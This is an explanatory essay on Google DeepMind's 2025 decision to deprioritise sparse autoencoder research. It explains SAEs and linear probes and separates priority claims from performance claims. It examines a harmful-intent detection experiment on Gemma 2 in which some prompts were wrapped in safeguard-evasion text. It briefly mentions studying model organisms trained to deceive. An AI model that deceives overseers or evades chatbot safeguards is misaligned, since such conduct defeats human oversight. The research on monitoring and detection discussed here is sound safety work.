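# Reading an AI lab's decision to deprioritize a research method

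## What Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025

On 26 March 2025, eight mechanistic interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind published a long forum post titled *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings to understand or explain its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that breaks a model's internal computations into pieces that a person may be able to understand. The team had put a great deal of effort into SAEs over the previous year and now planned to put in less.

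Deprioritizing a line of research means giving it less effort than before, whether or not the team stops it altogether. A team may do this because a tool failed, or because it has found something better to do than work on a tool that works tolerably well. The title puts "negative results" next to "deprioritising", so a reader can easily assume that the negative results were the whole reason for the decision. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours later in 2025 that he had written the post "slightly provocatively" to help shift the field's attention, and that people had often misread it as saying that SAEs don't work. He thought they were "a fairly useful tool" that had received too much of the field's effort.

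In the post, the team said partly that sparse autoencoders fail and partly that it had more promising work to do. Telling these reasons apart takes a little knowledge of how sparse autoencoders work.

### Activations, latents and probes

A language model turns text into numbers and does arithmetic on them in a series of layers. The intermediate results, called activations, are lists of perhaps several thousand numbers, one list per layer for each word or word-piece. Anyone who has the model can see all of these numbers, but interpreting them is harder. A single position in the list, called a "neuron", usually doesn't stand for just one thing. In October 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

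*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) gives the usual explanation, which combines two hypotheses. One is that a model represents a concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. The other is that a model fits in more directions than it has neurons by letting the patterns overlap slightly. If both are true, the concepts can be found, but not by looking at neurons one at a time.

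A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the packing. It is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define it in two steps. Take a list $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ activations. Then

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

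The first step turns the $n$ activations into a much longer list of $M$ numbers, and the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The second step uses the few survivors as weights. Each one multiplies its own column of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, and the sum of those columns (plus a constant) is $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, an approximation of the original activations. The columns form a dictionary, and each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Training looks for the dictionary that minimises

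$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0,$$

where the first term is the error of the approximation, the second counts the latents in use, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using one more. (Other versions of the tool keep the entries few by other means.)

Nobody specifies which concepts the network should learn, and nothing in the formula measures meaning. Researchers hope that if a dictionary has to describe every activation with only a handful of entries, each entry will come to match one concept. Lieberum and colleagues chose the word "latent" because earlier papers had used "feature" both for what the autoencoder learns and for the concepts the model may really use, and the two may differ.

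Suppose a model reads the sentence "The ferry passed under the Golden Gate Bridge." At the last word, its activations are a few thousand numbers with no evident meaning. A sparse autoencoder might rewrite them as 8 times latent A, plus 3 times latent B, plus 1 times latent C, plus some error. A researcher then looks up other texts on which latent A is active and finds that nearly all of them mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Latent B is active on texts about boats. No one can find a description that fits latent C. These weights are invented, but Templeton and colleagues found a real latent for the bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Its strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones extended to similar bridges and other monuments. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each word-piece, although the largest autoencoder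 had about 34 million.

A linear probe starts with a concept that the researcher has already picked. To build one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the researcher collects, for example, a thousand sentences that mention it and a thousand that don't, records the model's activations on each, and fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for the first set and low for the second. For a new sentence, the probe computes the sum and compares it with a threshold. This is ordinary statistics and older than mechanistic interpretability; Nanda described probes to 80,000 Hours as a "really simple, really boring technique". A probe takes little compute to train, but it needs labelled examples and detects only the concept it was built for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and may find a latent for something nobody thought to look for, but it first requires a long and expensive training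 run.

### Why so many researchers had invested by 2024

The excitement began with small models. In October 2023, Anthropic described how its researchers had split one layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human evaluator who did not know which were which scored the features as much easier to interpret than the neurons. The company concluded that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". That conclusion is attractive to a well-funded laboratory because money and staff tend to solve engineering problems.

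Three laboratories put resources into scaling sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's interpretability team made it "a major priority" (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) and published results from Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. A month later, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that they had trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on the activations of OpenAI's GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stated in April 2024 that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

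That August the Google DeepMind team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the company's open Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million latents in total. Lieberum and colleagues reported using more than a fifth as much computation as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and saving about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. This was modest for a large AI model but a lot for interpretability research, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours, "We never do that kind of thing."

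The applications that might follow if the method worked would justify the expense. Lieberum and colleagues mentioned detecting and fixing hallucinations (a model's confident inventions), explaining and debugging unexpected behaviour, and preventing deception by AI systems that act on their own. The team's theory of change, meaning its account of how the work should lead step by step to the outcome it wants, was roughly that better sparse autoencoders would give researchers a readable list of the concepts active in a model. That list would make many other interpretability tasks easier, and completing those tasks would make people better able to catch dangerous behaviour. If the list is incomplete or unclear, every later step gets harder, though not necessarily impossible.

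The researchers knew that this step was unproven. Lieberum and colleagues called sparse autoencoders "still an immature technique" in the paper that announced the release, and listed validating them and applying them to real tasks among the open problems. At the end of 2024, Nanda (2024) reviewed how well they had worked and their biggest problems in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a talk at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Nanda later said in the interview that the method had been "a bit of a craze" for most of that year.

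The eight people who announced the decision to deprioritize the method in March 2025 had helped develop it. Seven had co-written the Gemma Scope paper, and the eighth, Callum McDougall, had co-authored Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet. They knew the method's flaws and the resources it required from experience. They were also judging it against their own high hopes from earlier work.

### The wording of the announcement

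Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues presented the post as "a list of snippets" that they had not thought suitable for a paper. The eight signed it by name as members of one team, and they do not speak in it for the company or for Google DeepMind's other interpretability teams. Nanda wrote that the team disagreed about how much weight its own main test deserved, according to an exchange on X that Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, copied into the post's comments.

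In that test, the team checked whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests to a chatbot, and the results disappointed them. But Smith and colleagues wrote that these results were "not enough to pivot on their own". They attributed the pivot to the combination of their own test, other groups' results from around the same time, and known flaws in the latents.

The team said in the opening summary that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". It later described this as "research focused on understanding and improving SAEs", meaning work on sparse autoencoders themselves, such as new training methods or better reconstruction scores. SAEs would remain "a tool in our toolkit" for investigations that use an existing SAE to find out why a model did something odd.

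The line between the two was not clear to everyone. Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, opened the exchange on X by saying that he was a bit confused, perhaps because people differ over what counts as fundamental SAE research. The post added to the confusion because a good part of it is research on improving SAEs. Smith and colleagues compared ways of training them on chat conversations, and proposed a change to the training formula that would get rid of latents that are active too often. For this strand of research, "deprioritising" was close to stopping. When a commenter questioned the proposed change, the team replied that they would probably have checked the idea further "if we were continuing with SAE work".

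The team deprioritized the method "for the moment", according to the summary, or "at least for the short term", according to the longer conclusions. Neither gives a date for revisiting the decision.

Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful in some situations, above all for exploring failures in a model that nobody can yet explain. They said twice that they did not think SAEs were useless or that nobody should work on them, and that they were "not committing to giving up on SAEs". They advised people who continued this work to spend much less time on small gains in the trade-off between few latents and accurate reconstruction, and more on finding out what limits SAEs in practical tasks. They also conceded that it is very hard to tell a fundamental flaw in the method from one that somebody will fix.

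Besides changing its research priorities, the team gave an unfavourable judgement of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) themselves. It called them "unlikely to be a magic bullet". It did not expect SAEs, or related methods that learn similar dictionaries, to be a game-changer any time soon, and added that they "plausibly never will be". There is therefore some basis for citing the post as bad news for SAEs. But the team was judging whether the method would transform interpretability as a whole, and a tool can fall far short of that and still be useful.

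The team was more tentative about the rest of the field, which they "speculate" is "over-invested" in SAEs. They reasoned that the large investment had been "most justified" by the hope of a transformation, which now looked less likely. This is an argument about how much effort SAEs should get, so someone could accept it in full and still want dozens of people working on them.

The team described what it planned to do instead in half a sentence. It would explore "model diffing", which means comparing two versions of a model to find what has changed. It would also interpret "model organisms" of deception, which are models that researchers train to deceive so that they can study how the deception works, and try to interpret "thinking" models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. These alternatives matter because of opportunity cost, since a month that a researcher spends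 improving sparse autoencoders can't be spent studying models that deceive. Smith and colleagues did not estimate what any of the new directions would yield, so readers can't tell how strongly the team preferred them.

The team said it could return to SAE research if it saw "a particularly important and tractable research direction" or "significant progress on some of [SAEs'] core issues". It cited Matryoshka SAEs, a variant with a modified training objective, as a hopeful sign. They had reduced feature absorption, a flaw in which a specific latent takes over part of the work of a more general one. In Nanda's example from the interview, a latent for the word "elephant" also represents the fact that the word starts with E, so the latent for words starting with E does not activate on "elephant".

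In December 2025, the team explained a wider change of strategy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and Google DeepMind released a new, larger collection of sparse autoencoders, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

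## How "not our priority" differs from "does not work"

Google DeepMind's team announced that it would work less on sparse autoencoders, and reported in the same post that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than a simpler method. The first claim is about the team's priorities and the second is about how well the method works, so a reader can accept either one and reject the other.

A priority claim is about a team. It has the form: for team $T$, with goals $G$, options $O$ and time $H$, method $X$ has a lower expected value per unit of effort than the best alternative. In symbols,

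$$v_{T,G,H}(X) \;<\; \max_{Y \in O,\; Y \neq X} v_{T,G,H}(Y),$$

where $v$ is how far the team can expect to advance its goals, in the time it has, with one more unit of effort on a line of work. Change the team, its goals, its options or its deadline, and the claim may turn from true to false although nothing about the method has changed.

A performance claim is a claim that a method does, or fails to do, a task to some standard, which may be a fixed score, chance, or a rival method's score. "This sparse autoencoder picks out harmful requests less accurately than a linear probe does" is a complete performance claim, and anyone with the model, the autoencoder and the prompts can rerun the test. To check the priority claim, an outsider would need to know what else the eight researchers could have done in the same months, how well they would have done it, and what they wanted to achieve.

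Neither claim implies the other, and every combination of the two occurs. Anthropic's small autoencoder of 2023 worked in one sense, since an evaluator found its features much easier to interpret than neurons, and the company then made larger ones a priority. Linear probes also worked, detecting harmful requests almost perfectly in Google DeepMind's test. Smith and colleagues expected many practical uses for them in monitoring advanced models, but did not name them among the research directions the team planned to take up next. Perhaps probes already worked so well, and with so little compute, that putting them to use mattered more than studying them further.

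A method can also fail and remain a priority. Governments funded fusion for decades even though no reactor supplied power to a grid, because one that did would be worth a great deal. In the last combination, a method fails and is not a priority. Smith and colleagues, for example, tried mixing the prompts from their probing experiment into an autoencoder's training data, saw no significant difference, and stayed with a simpler recipe.

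The two claims are related. A poor result usually lowers the value a team can expect from more work on a method, but it can raise that value if it exposes a flaw that someone knows how to fix. Smith and colleagues noted that even a failed test would leave researchers with a way to measure later progress.

### Four meanings of "does not work"

"Does not work" is a claim about performance that doesn't specify the task or the standard. People supply them in at least four ways, and each resulting claim would take different evidence to settle.

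The harshest reading is that the method has no effect at all. For a sparse autoencoder, this would mean that its latents are no more meaningful than random directions. This reading was rejected by Smith and colleagues, who saw "far more structure than you would expect by random chance". *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper by other researchers for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, later tested it directly by training four leading kinds of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. That is more than nothing, but it undermines the use of accurate reconstruction as a sign that the latents mean something.

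A much weaker reading is that the method loses to a baseline on some task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made a claim of this kind and kept its conditions attached. In several uses where sparse autoencoders had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets, they got similar results with simple methods that need no autoencoder. They took this as a sign of the shortcomings of "current SAEs" and added that they could not rule out usefulness on other tasks. (Two of the paper's authors, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also signed the March 2025 post.)

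The size of the loss also matters. A standard of "beats the probe" would count any loss as a failure, but Google DeepMind's team had planned to count a narrow one as a good sign, as long as the autoencoder did the task in a different enough way. In the exchange on X that Marks copied under the post, Nanda wrote that "close but worse performance" would have been fine. The problem was the size of the gap, which Nanda took to mean that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concepts.

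"Does not work" can also mean that the method falls short of what people hoped for. Nanda described very ambitious early hopes that sparse autoencoders would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent them crisply, and ideally break a model's activations down completely into interpretable concepts. Marks replied that many people had seen the method as a step towards an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation, and that those people "probably do have a big update to make". Marks had never expected that much, and was content to treat sparse autoencoders as a fancy form of clustering with a loose link to the model's internal mechanisms. The two researchers could agree on the results and still be disappointed to very different degrees, because disappointment depends on what each person expected.

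Finally, "does not work" can mean that nobody will ever make the method work. An experiment can show that an autoencoder lost to a probe, but experiments on today's autoencoders can't establish this broader claim. That would take an argument about the method itself, for instance that models have no crisp set of concepts for any dictionary to find. Smith and colleagues were unsure whether such "true concepts" exist and doubted that every known flaw could be fixed, but they did not claim to have such an argument. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, which discusses a comparison of sparse autoencoders with standard baselines, says that some future form of the tool might prove useful even if the current ones are not. It calls it reasonable for people with a promising idea to carry on, and only cautions against confusing this with a belief that sparse autoencoders "in their current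 form are great".

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Philosophers of science make a similar distinction for theories. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan separated accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, which requires evidence. To pursue it is to work on it by stating it more precisely, applying it to new areas, and drawing out and testing its consequences. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) reviews the distinction and gives cases where one is warranted without the other. Everyone who uses Thomas Schelling's model of social segregation knows it is a gross simplification, but researchers still find it worth exploring.

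The distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it doesn't fit sparse autoencoders perfectly, because a tool isn't true or false. The closest equivalent to accepting a tool is relying on it. The team gave up much of its pursuit of sparse autoencoders but planned to keep using existing ones.

According to von Eckardt's summary in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (1990), Laudan holds that it is rational to pursue a research tradition that is making faster progress than any of its rivals, where progress means solving problems more effectively over time. Von Eckardt criticised this rule with cognitive science in mind, which was then a young field. Duerr and Fischer object to it using the history of general relativity. Einstein's theory attracted intense work from 1915 until the late 1920s, then stagnated on the margins of physics until its successful revival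 in the mid-to-late 1950s. A physicist who pursued only theories that were making fast progress would have dropped it in 1940, but progress can be slow simply because few people are working on something.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned partly in Laudan's way. They argued that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, "it should not be so hard" to find convincing cases where they beat baselines. The excuse that works for general relativity mostly doesn't apply here, because three well-funded laboratories had put a great deal of effort into the method by March 2025. A defender could still say that much of this effort went into the wrong part of the problem. The team partly agreed, since it told researchers still working on the method to worry less about reconstruction scores.

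Later philosophers have proposed other signs of promise, such as how fertile an idea is or how coherent it could become. Others follow Charles Sanders Peirce in weighing the expected benefits of pursuing an idea against the resources required. Peirce observed that there are overwhelmingly many hypotheses, and that testing each one takes a great deal of "time, energy, and money". Nyrup, in a thesis at Durham, develops Peirce's "economy of research" into a family of decision-theoretic models. Duerr and Fischer likewise weigh what a project can be expected to teach against the resources it will take. They separate the absolute question of whether an idea is worth pursuing at all from the comparative question of whether it is more worth pursuing than other projects competing for the same resources. The comparison is easy when two projects differ only in expected gain or only in the resources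 they need, but usually they differ in both, and someone has to make a judgement.

This distinction explains a passage in the post that can look evasive. Smith and colleagues wrote that "future SAE work is valuable" and also that they would mostly stop doing it. The first statement answers the absolute question, and the second answers the comparative question for one team. Duerr and Fischer also ask who is evaluating, because different funders, for example, may hope for different gains and face different costs. They add that scientists can pursue rival ideas side by side, since each may be promising in a different area. One team's negative answer is therefore compatible with another's positive answer, even when both have read the same papers.

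Duerr and Fischer also point out that scientists properly rely on analogies, hunches and rules of thumb when deciding what to pursue, though these would be far too weak to justify accepting a theory. It should likewise be reasonable for a team to drop a method on evidence that would never support a paper declaring it a failure. Smith and colleagues admitted that "you can't update too much off of the evidence" from practical tasks, and changed direction anyway. That is reasonable for a priority decision, but reading it as a claim about the method's performance assumes stronger evidence than the decision needed.

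### The unspoken "in view of our goals"

People confuse the two claims partly because speakers often leave their goals unstated. *Modality and Language* (von Fintel, 2006) gives the example "To get home in time, you have to take a taxi." In conversation, this is often shortened to "You have to take a taxi," which is clear to someone who knows about the deadline, but someone who doesn't may conclude that the buses aren't running.

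The linguist Angelika Kratzer's *What 'Must' and 'Can' Must and Can Mean* (1977) began the account of sentences with words like "must" and "can" that most linguists now use. A speaker can spell out the background for "must": in view of what the law provides, John must go to jail; in view of the present state of his nose, John must sneeze. These phrases aren't redundant, as they would be if "must" had one meaning for laws, another for evidence and so on. Lecture notes by Menéndez-Benito (2007) quote Kratzer's conclusion that when the phrase is absent, such words need a piece of information "provided by the context of use".

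In the developed theory, the context supplies both the relevant facts and a set of ideals or goals. Von Fintel shows why these have to be separate. Suppose a city bans double parking and fines offenders, and Robin has double-parked. "Robin must pay a fine" seems true, but if everybody obeyed the bylaws, nobody would double-park and nobody would pay a fine. The theory therefore holds the facts fixed, including Robin's offence, and uses the bylaws only to rank what could happen next.

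Kaufmann (2026), in *Priority modality*, gives the ranking as follows. Let $g$ be the set of goals. An outcome $u$ is at least as good as an outcome $v$ if $u$ meets every goal that $v$ meets:

$$\{p \in g : p \text{ is true in } v\} \subseteq \{p \in g : p \text{ is true in } u\}.$$

"It ought to be that $A$" is true if $A$ holds in all the best outcomes the facts allow, where an outcome is among the best if no other is strictly better. "Ought" is also weaker than "have to", since one can say without contradiction that Mary ought to get her cat vaccinated but doesn't have to.

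In a simplified example where outcomes are certain, a team must choose between two projects for the coming year. If it compares versions of a model, it will learn to detect deception in today's systems but won't get a complete list of the model's concepts. If it improves sparse autoencoders, it will get the list but won't learn to detect deception. Which project it ought to choose depends on its goals, even though sparse autoencoders perform the same in every case. If its only goal is to detect deception, "we ought to compare models" is true. If its only goal is to get the list, "we ought to improve sparse autoencoders" is true. If it has both goals, each project meets one that the other doesn't, so both are among the best options and neither "ought" is true.

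Research decisions depend on probabilities, which Kratzer's ranking does not include. Stephen Finlay's account of evaluative words does include them. *Confusion of Tongues*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of Finlay's book of the same name, explains that on this view, calling something "good" means roughly that its properties raise the probability of its contributing to whatever ends are salient in the conversation. "The best use of our effort" would then be the use most likely to serve those ends, and the speaker can leave the ends unstated as long as listeners already know them.

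When a team writes in a forum post that it is moving on from a method, its members know that the decision reflects their goals for the year. Readers often don't know those goals, so they may assume the decision reflects what the method can do and mistake a claim about priorities for a claim about performance.

### Eight sentences from the announcement

The March 2025 post mixes four kinds of statement: the team's priorities, results on particular tasks, judgements of the method, and advice to the rest of the field. The table sorts eight of these statements by kind and lists any limits Smith and colleagues placed on each.

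| Words from the post | Kind of statement | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "we are deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" | Team priority | This team; research on the tool, as opposed to its use |
| "we are not committing to giving up on SAEs" | Team priority | This team; no date for a return |
| "SAEs underperformed linear probes" | Task result | Detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data |
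| "We found SAEs fairly helpful for debugging low quality datasets" | Task result | The team's own datasets |
| "it is evidence against SAEs being the right tool" | Judgement of the method | "for things we want to do in practice" |
| "a gamechanger any time soon and plausibly never will be" (after "not likely to be") | Judgement of the method | A very high standard; "plausibly" |
| "the interpretability community is somewhat over invested in SAEs" | Advice to the field | "we speculate" |
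| "should focus much less on hill-climbing on sparsity reconstruction trade-offs" | Advice to the field | For people who continue the work |

The table shows that the post makes claims about performance as well as priority, so it can't be read as only a preference for other work. The "gamechanger" sentence is a forecast about whether sparse autoencoders will transform interpretability for anyone, not just for this team. It also covers transcoders and crosscoders, two related tools, so the forecast applies to a family of methods. Of the four meanings of "does not work", it is closest to falling short of hopes, but applied to the future.

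Some sentences are hard to classify as one or the other. "The right tool for things we want to do in practice" is a judgement of the method, but "we want" makes that judgement depend on the team's goals. "Over invested" sounds like a measurement, but the right amount of investment depends on the goal. That goal, the hoped-for transformation of interpretability, appears only in the previous sentence.

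Moving from one kind of statement to another also requires an extra premise. To judge sparse autoencoders by the test they lost, the team had to assume that good ones would have won or come close. Marks disputed this, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not help a detector built on a few of its latents cope with unfamiliar prompts. In that case, the result would show a limit of interpretability in general. Turning the judgement into advice for the field requires assuming that other researchers have roughly the same goals and equally good alternatives.

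The team did not always state the conditions that limited its claims. One heading in the post reads "Is it surprising that SAEs didn't work?", without naming a task or a standard. The discussion under it is about detectors for harmful intent and ends with the view that it is hard to draw a clear conclusion. A reader who skims the headings may conclude that SAEs don't work for any purpose.

### Is the distinction real, and did the team mean it?

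One objection is that the distinction does not hold, because nothing is useful except for some purpose. Every performance claim relies on a task and a standard that someone chose with a goal in mind. Finlay (2014), in *The Pragmatics of Normative Disagreement*, notes that many people have taken words like "good" and "ought" to refer to a relation to some standard, desire or end that can vary. If that is right, "works" may be as relative as "is worth our time".

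Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper for ICML 2026, that sparse autoencoders may be weaker for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They use this distinction to reconcile the method's negative and positive results. If they are right, whether sparse autoencoders work depends on the task.

Once the task and the standard are fixed, whether a method works doesn't depend on which team is asking, what else it could be doing, or when its funding runs out. Two teams with opposite goals have to agree on whether the autoencoder scored below the probe, but they can still make opposite decisions without either being wrong.

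The objection has some force when the standard is "better than the best alternative", because a new baseline can then turn a success into a failure, just as a new option can change a team's priorities. Marks gave an example from an exercise in which researchers had to find out what was wrong with a model. Sparse autoencoders had looked impressive there until a simple semantic search turned out to be a good baseline. Still, the alternatives in a performance claim are other ways of doing the same task, while those in a priority claim are other uses of researchers' time. Semantic search is another way to find out what is wrong with a model, whereas studying "thinking" models is a different project that researchers could spend their time on. The objection does defeat the bare statement "SAEs are useless", because it specifies neither the task a performance claim needs nor the team a priority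 claim needs.

The other objection is that the eight researchers may have thought the method had failed and added the conditions to be polite. They had helped build sparse autoencoders, and they had friends and colleagues who still worked on them. People use phrases like "for the moment" and "a tool in our toolkit" when they want to soften a negative verdict on a project. Arthur Conmy, one of the eight, was blunter on X, writing that sparse autoencoders were "still underperforming relative to investment from the field" and that many things would have to go right before they had any real direct value to safety.

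Politeness probably doesn't explain the team's wording. The team told others in the field that they had probably over-invested, and put "Negative Results" in the title. People who soften a verdict to spare feelings don't usually leave in "plausibly never will be". Conmy's remark that the method underperformed relative to investment is also consistent with the post. It compares results with effort, and a method can fall short by that measure while doing several things tolerably well.

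Many of the conditions also commit the team to something definite, which mere politeness rarely does. Smith and colleagues expected the method to help debug mysterious failures in models, and they named the kinds of progress that might bring them back to it. They also pointed out that their test had been unfair to sparse autoencoders in one way, because they had used them to find and remove misleading patterns in the data, and the competing probes benefited from the cleaning. On X, where he didn't need his colleagues' agreement, Nanda was unsure whether the search for new hypotheses, the use that best suited sparse autoencoders, should be the field's central focus, but he leaned towards yes.

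None of this proves what eight people privately thought. But a reader can still assess most of the conditions by checking whether sparse autoencoders help with debugging, or whether someone has fixed the flaws the team listed. The exception is "for the moment", which has no date, so no later event could show that the team didn't mean it.

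## What one test of harmful-intent detection could show

The claim that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "underperformed linear probes" rests on one experiment with one language model. Smith and colleagues wanted a task that they could score objectively, that mattered to people outside interpretability, and on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose harmful-intent detection, in which a classifier reads a prompt to a chatbot and decides whether the user is asking for something harmful.

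### The prediction

The team expected SAEs to outperform a linear probe only on prompts unlike the training data. A probe learns from labels and an SAE doesn't, which gives the probe an advantage on familiar prompts. But a probe also has one weight for each of several thousand activations, so it can combine many weak cues, including some that hold only in the training data. For example, if every harmless training prompt were a question and every harmful one an instruction, a probe could score well by detecting question marks, but it would then misclassify harmful questions.

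A sparse probe has far less room for this. It uses only $k$ latents out of the whole dictionary:

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = b + \sum_{i \in I} w_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x}), \qquad |I| = k,$$

where $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly latent $i$ is active and $I$ is the chosen set. The team assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of basic concepts such as danger, violence and profanity, and that an SAE would have a latent, or a small cluster of latents, for each. A probe that may use only a few latents should then pick the ones that matter and leave out the accidental patterns.

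### The set-up

The team used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and read its activations at layer 20, where probing worked most reliably. Harmful training prompts came from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The out-of-distribution test used AdvBench (another collection of harmful requests), an internal set of chat data, and a benchmark of prompts that sound toxic but aren't.

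The team then made the task harder by altering some of the prompts. It wrapped some harmful requests in the kind of text people use to get around a chatbot's safeguards. In other prompts, it kept the alarming text but asked the model only to do something harmless with it, so the correct label became "harmless". The team used different alterations for training and for the out-of-distribution test, and when an alteration came in a range of strengths, it trained on the weaker ones. The labels described what the user wanted, whether or not the model would have refused. This gave 4,046 training, 1,014 validation and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

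For the sparse probes, the team tried the original Gemma Scope SAEs and versions it had fine-tuned on chat data, in case the originals had missed concepts specific to chat. It chose the $k$ latents either by taking those whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless training prompts, or by fitting a regression with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. Both methods gave similar results.

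### The results

The score was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(\mathbf{x}_{\text{harmful}}) > s(\mathbf{x}_{\text{harmless}})\big).$$

Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

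The linear probe was almost perfect everywhere, as the first row of the table shows. For the other two rows, the team trained a linear probe on $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, the SAE's approximation of the activations, instead of the activations themselves.

| | Training prompts | Held-out prompts of the same kind | Out-of-distribution prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, AUROC | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
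| Loss from probing the original SAE's approximation | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss from probing the fine-tuned SAE's approximation | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

Smith and colleagues do not name the unit of the losses. If it is AUROC, the out-of-distribution score falls from about 0.999 with the ordinary probe to about 0.95 with the original SAE. The probe using the SAE would then rank about one in 20 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts the wrong way round, compared with about one in 1,000 for the ordinary probe. There was almost no loss on familiar prompts. The SAE had kept enough information to separate the prompts the probe was trained for, but had lost some of the information that carries over to new ones.

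The results for sparse probes are less clear because the post describes them differently in two places. In the summary, a probe on a single latent is "much worse" and can't fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents can fit it and does well on new prompts of the same kind, but does "distinctly worse" out of distribution. In the detailed results, five or more latents "largely" close the gap to the linear probe, "although generally a small gap remains", and the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE comes close to the linear probe in some cases. According to the summary, fine-tuning closed only about half the gap.

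These descriptions may be compatible, since five latents could account for most of the performance and 20 for all of it. Both passages also say that sparse probes transferred worse than the linear probe, the opposite of the prediction. They disagree about how much worse, which matters because coming close to the linear probe would have counted as a good sign. Both could be right, since near a perfect score a small gap in AUROC can be a large difference in errors, as with the losses in the table. The post's text gives no figures for the sparse probes that would settle this.

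### Four explanations, and what each would mean for SAEs

The sparse probes had no trouble with new prompts of the familiar kind, so they had not merely memorised the training set. Smith and colleagues concluded that they had relied more than the linear probe did on patterns that stop holding when the data changes. They offered four possible reasons:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not let a sparse probe capture it.
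- It may be simple, but the SAE may have learned the concepts in a distorted form.
- Some of the necessary concepts may be missing from the dictionary altogether, so the probe has to approximate them with whatever latents it has.
- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as real ones, so that a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

The team guessed that several of these were true at once. Distorted or missing concepts would mean that researchers are not yet good enough at training SAEs, so the method itself may still be viable. The two findings about fine-tuning and reconstruction fit this explanation best. More suitable training data helped, and a linear probe on the SAE's approximation lost accuracy. A limit on the number of latents cannot explain that loss, because the probe could use everything the SAE had kept.

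If accidental patterns were the problem, a person could read the descriptions of the latents and remove the irrelevant latents. The team thought it had in effect already done this by using the SAE to clean the data.

Only the possibility that harmful intent isn't simple would count against SAEs in general, and even that might not. People who monitor chatbots want to detect concepts like harmful intent, so a method that doesn't isolate those concepts has a serious limitation, even if it describes the model faithfully. But harmful intent may just be a vague category that depends on the values of whoever wrote the labels. The team noted a problem with this defence of SAEs, since a linear probe trained on the same vague labels generalised very well.

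### Clean data and a baseline at the ceiling

The team began cleaning the data after an early version of the experiment, in which one of the best latents for telling the two datasets apart seemed to respond to question marks. They found that Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They removed this and other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues admitted that with linear probes alone, they might never have noticed the problem unless they had read through the data by hand. The linear probe then benefited from the cleaned data.

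The test also could not have shown an advantage for SAEs, only a disadvantage, because the linear probe scored 0.999 and a sparse probe could at best tie with it. This is a drawback in a task chosen because SAEs might do better on it. The team could not have known this beforehand, and said that the linear probe's performance surprised them.

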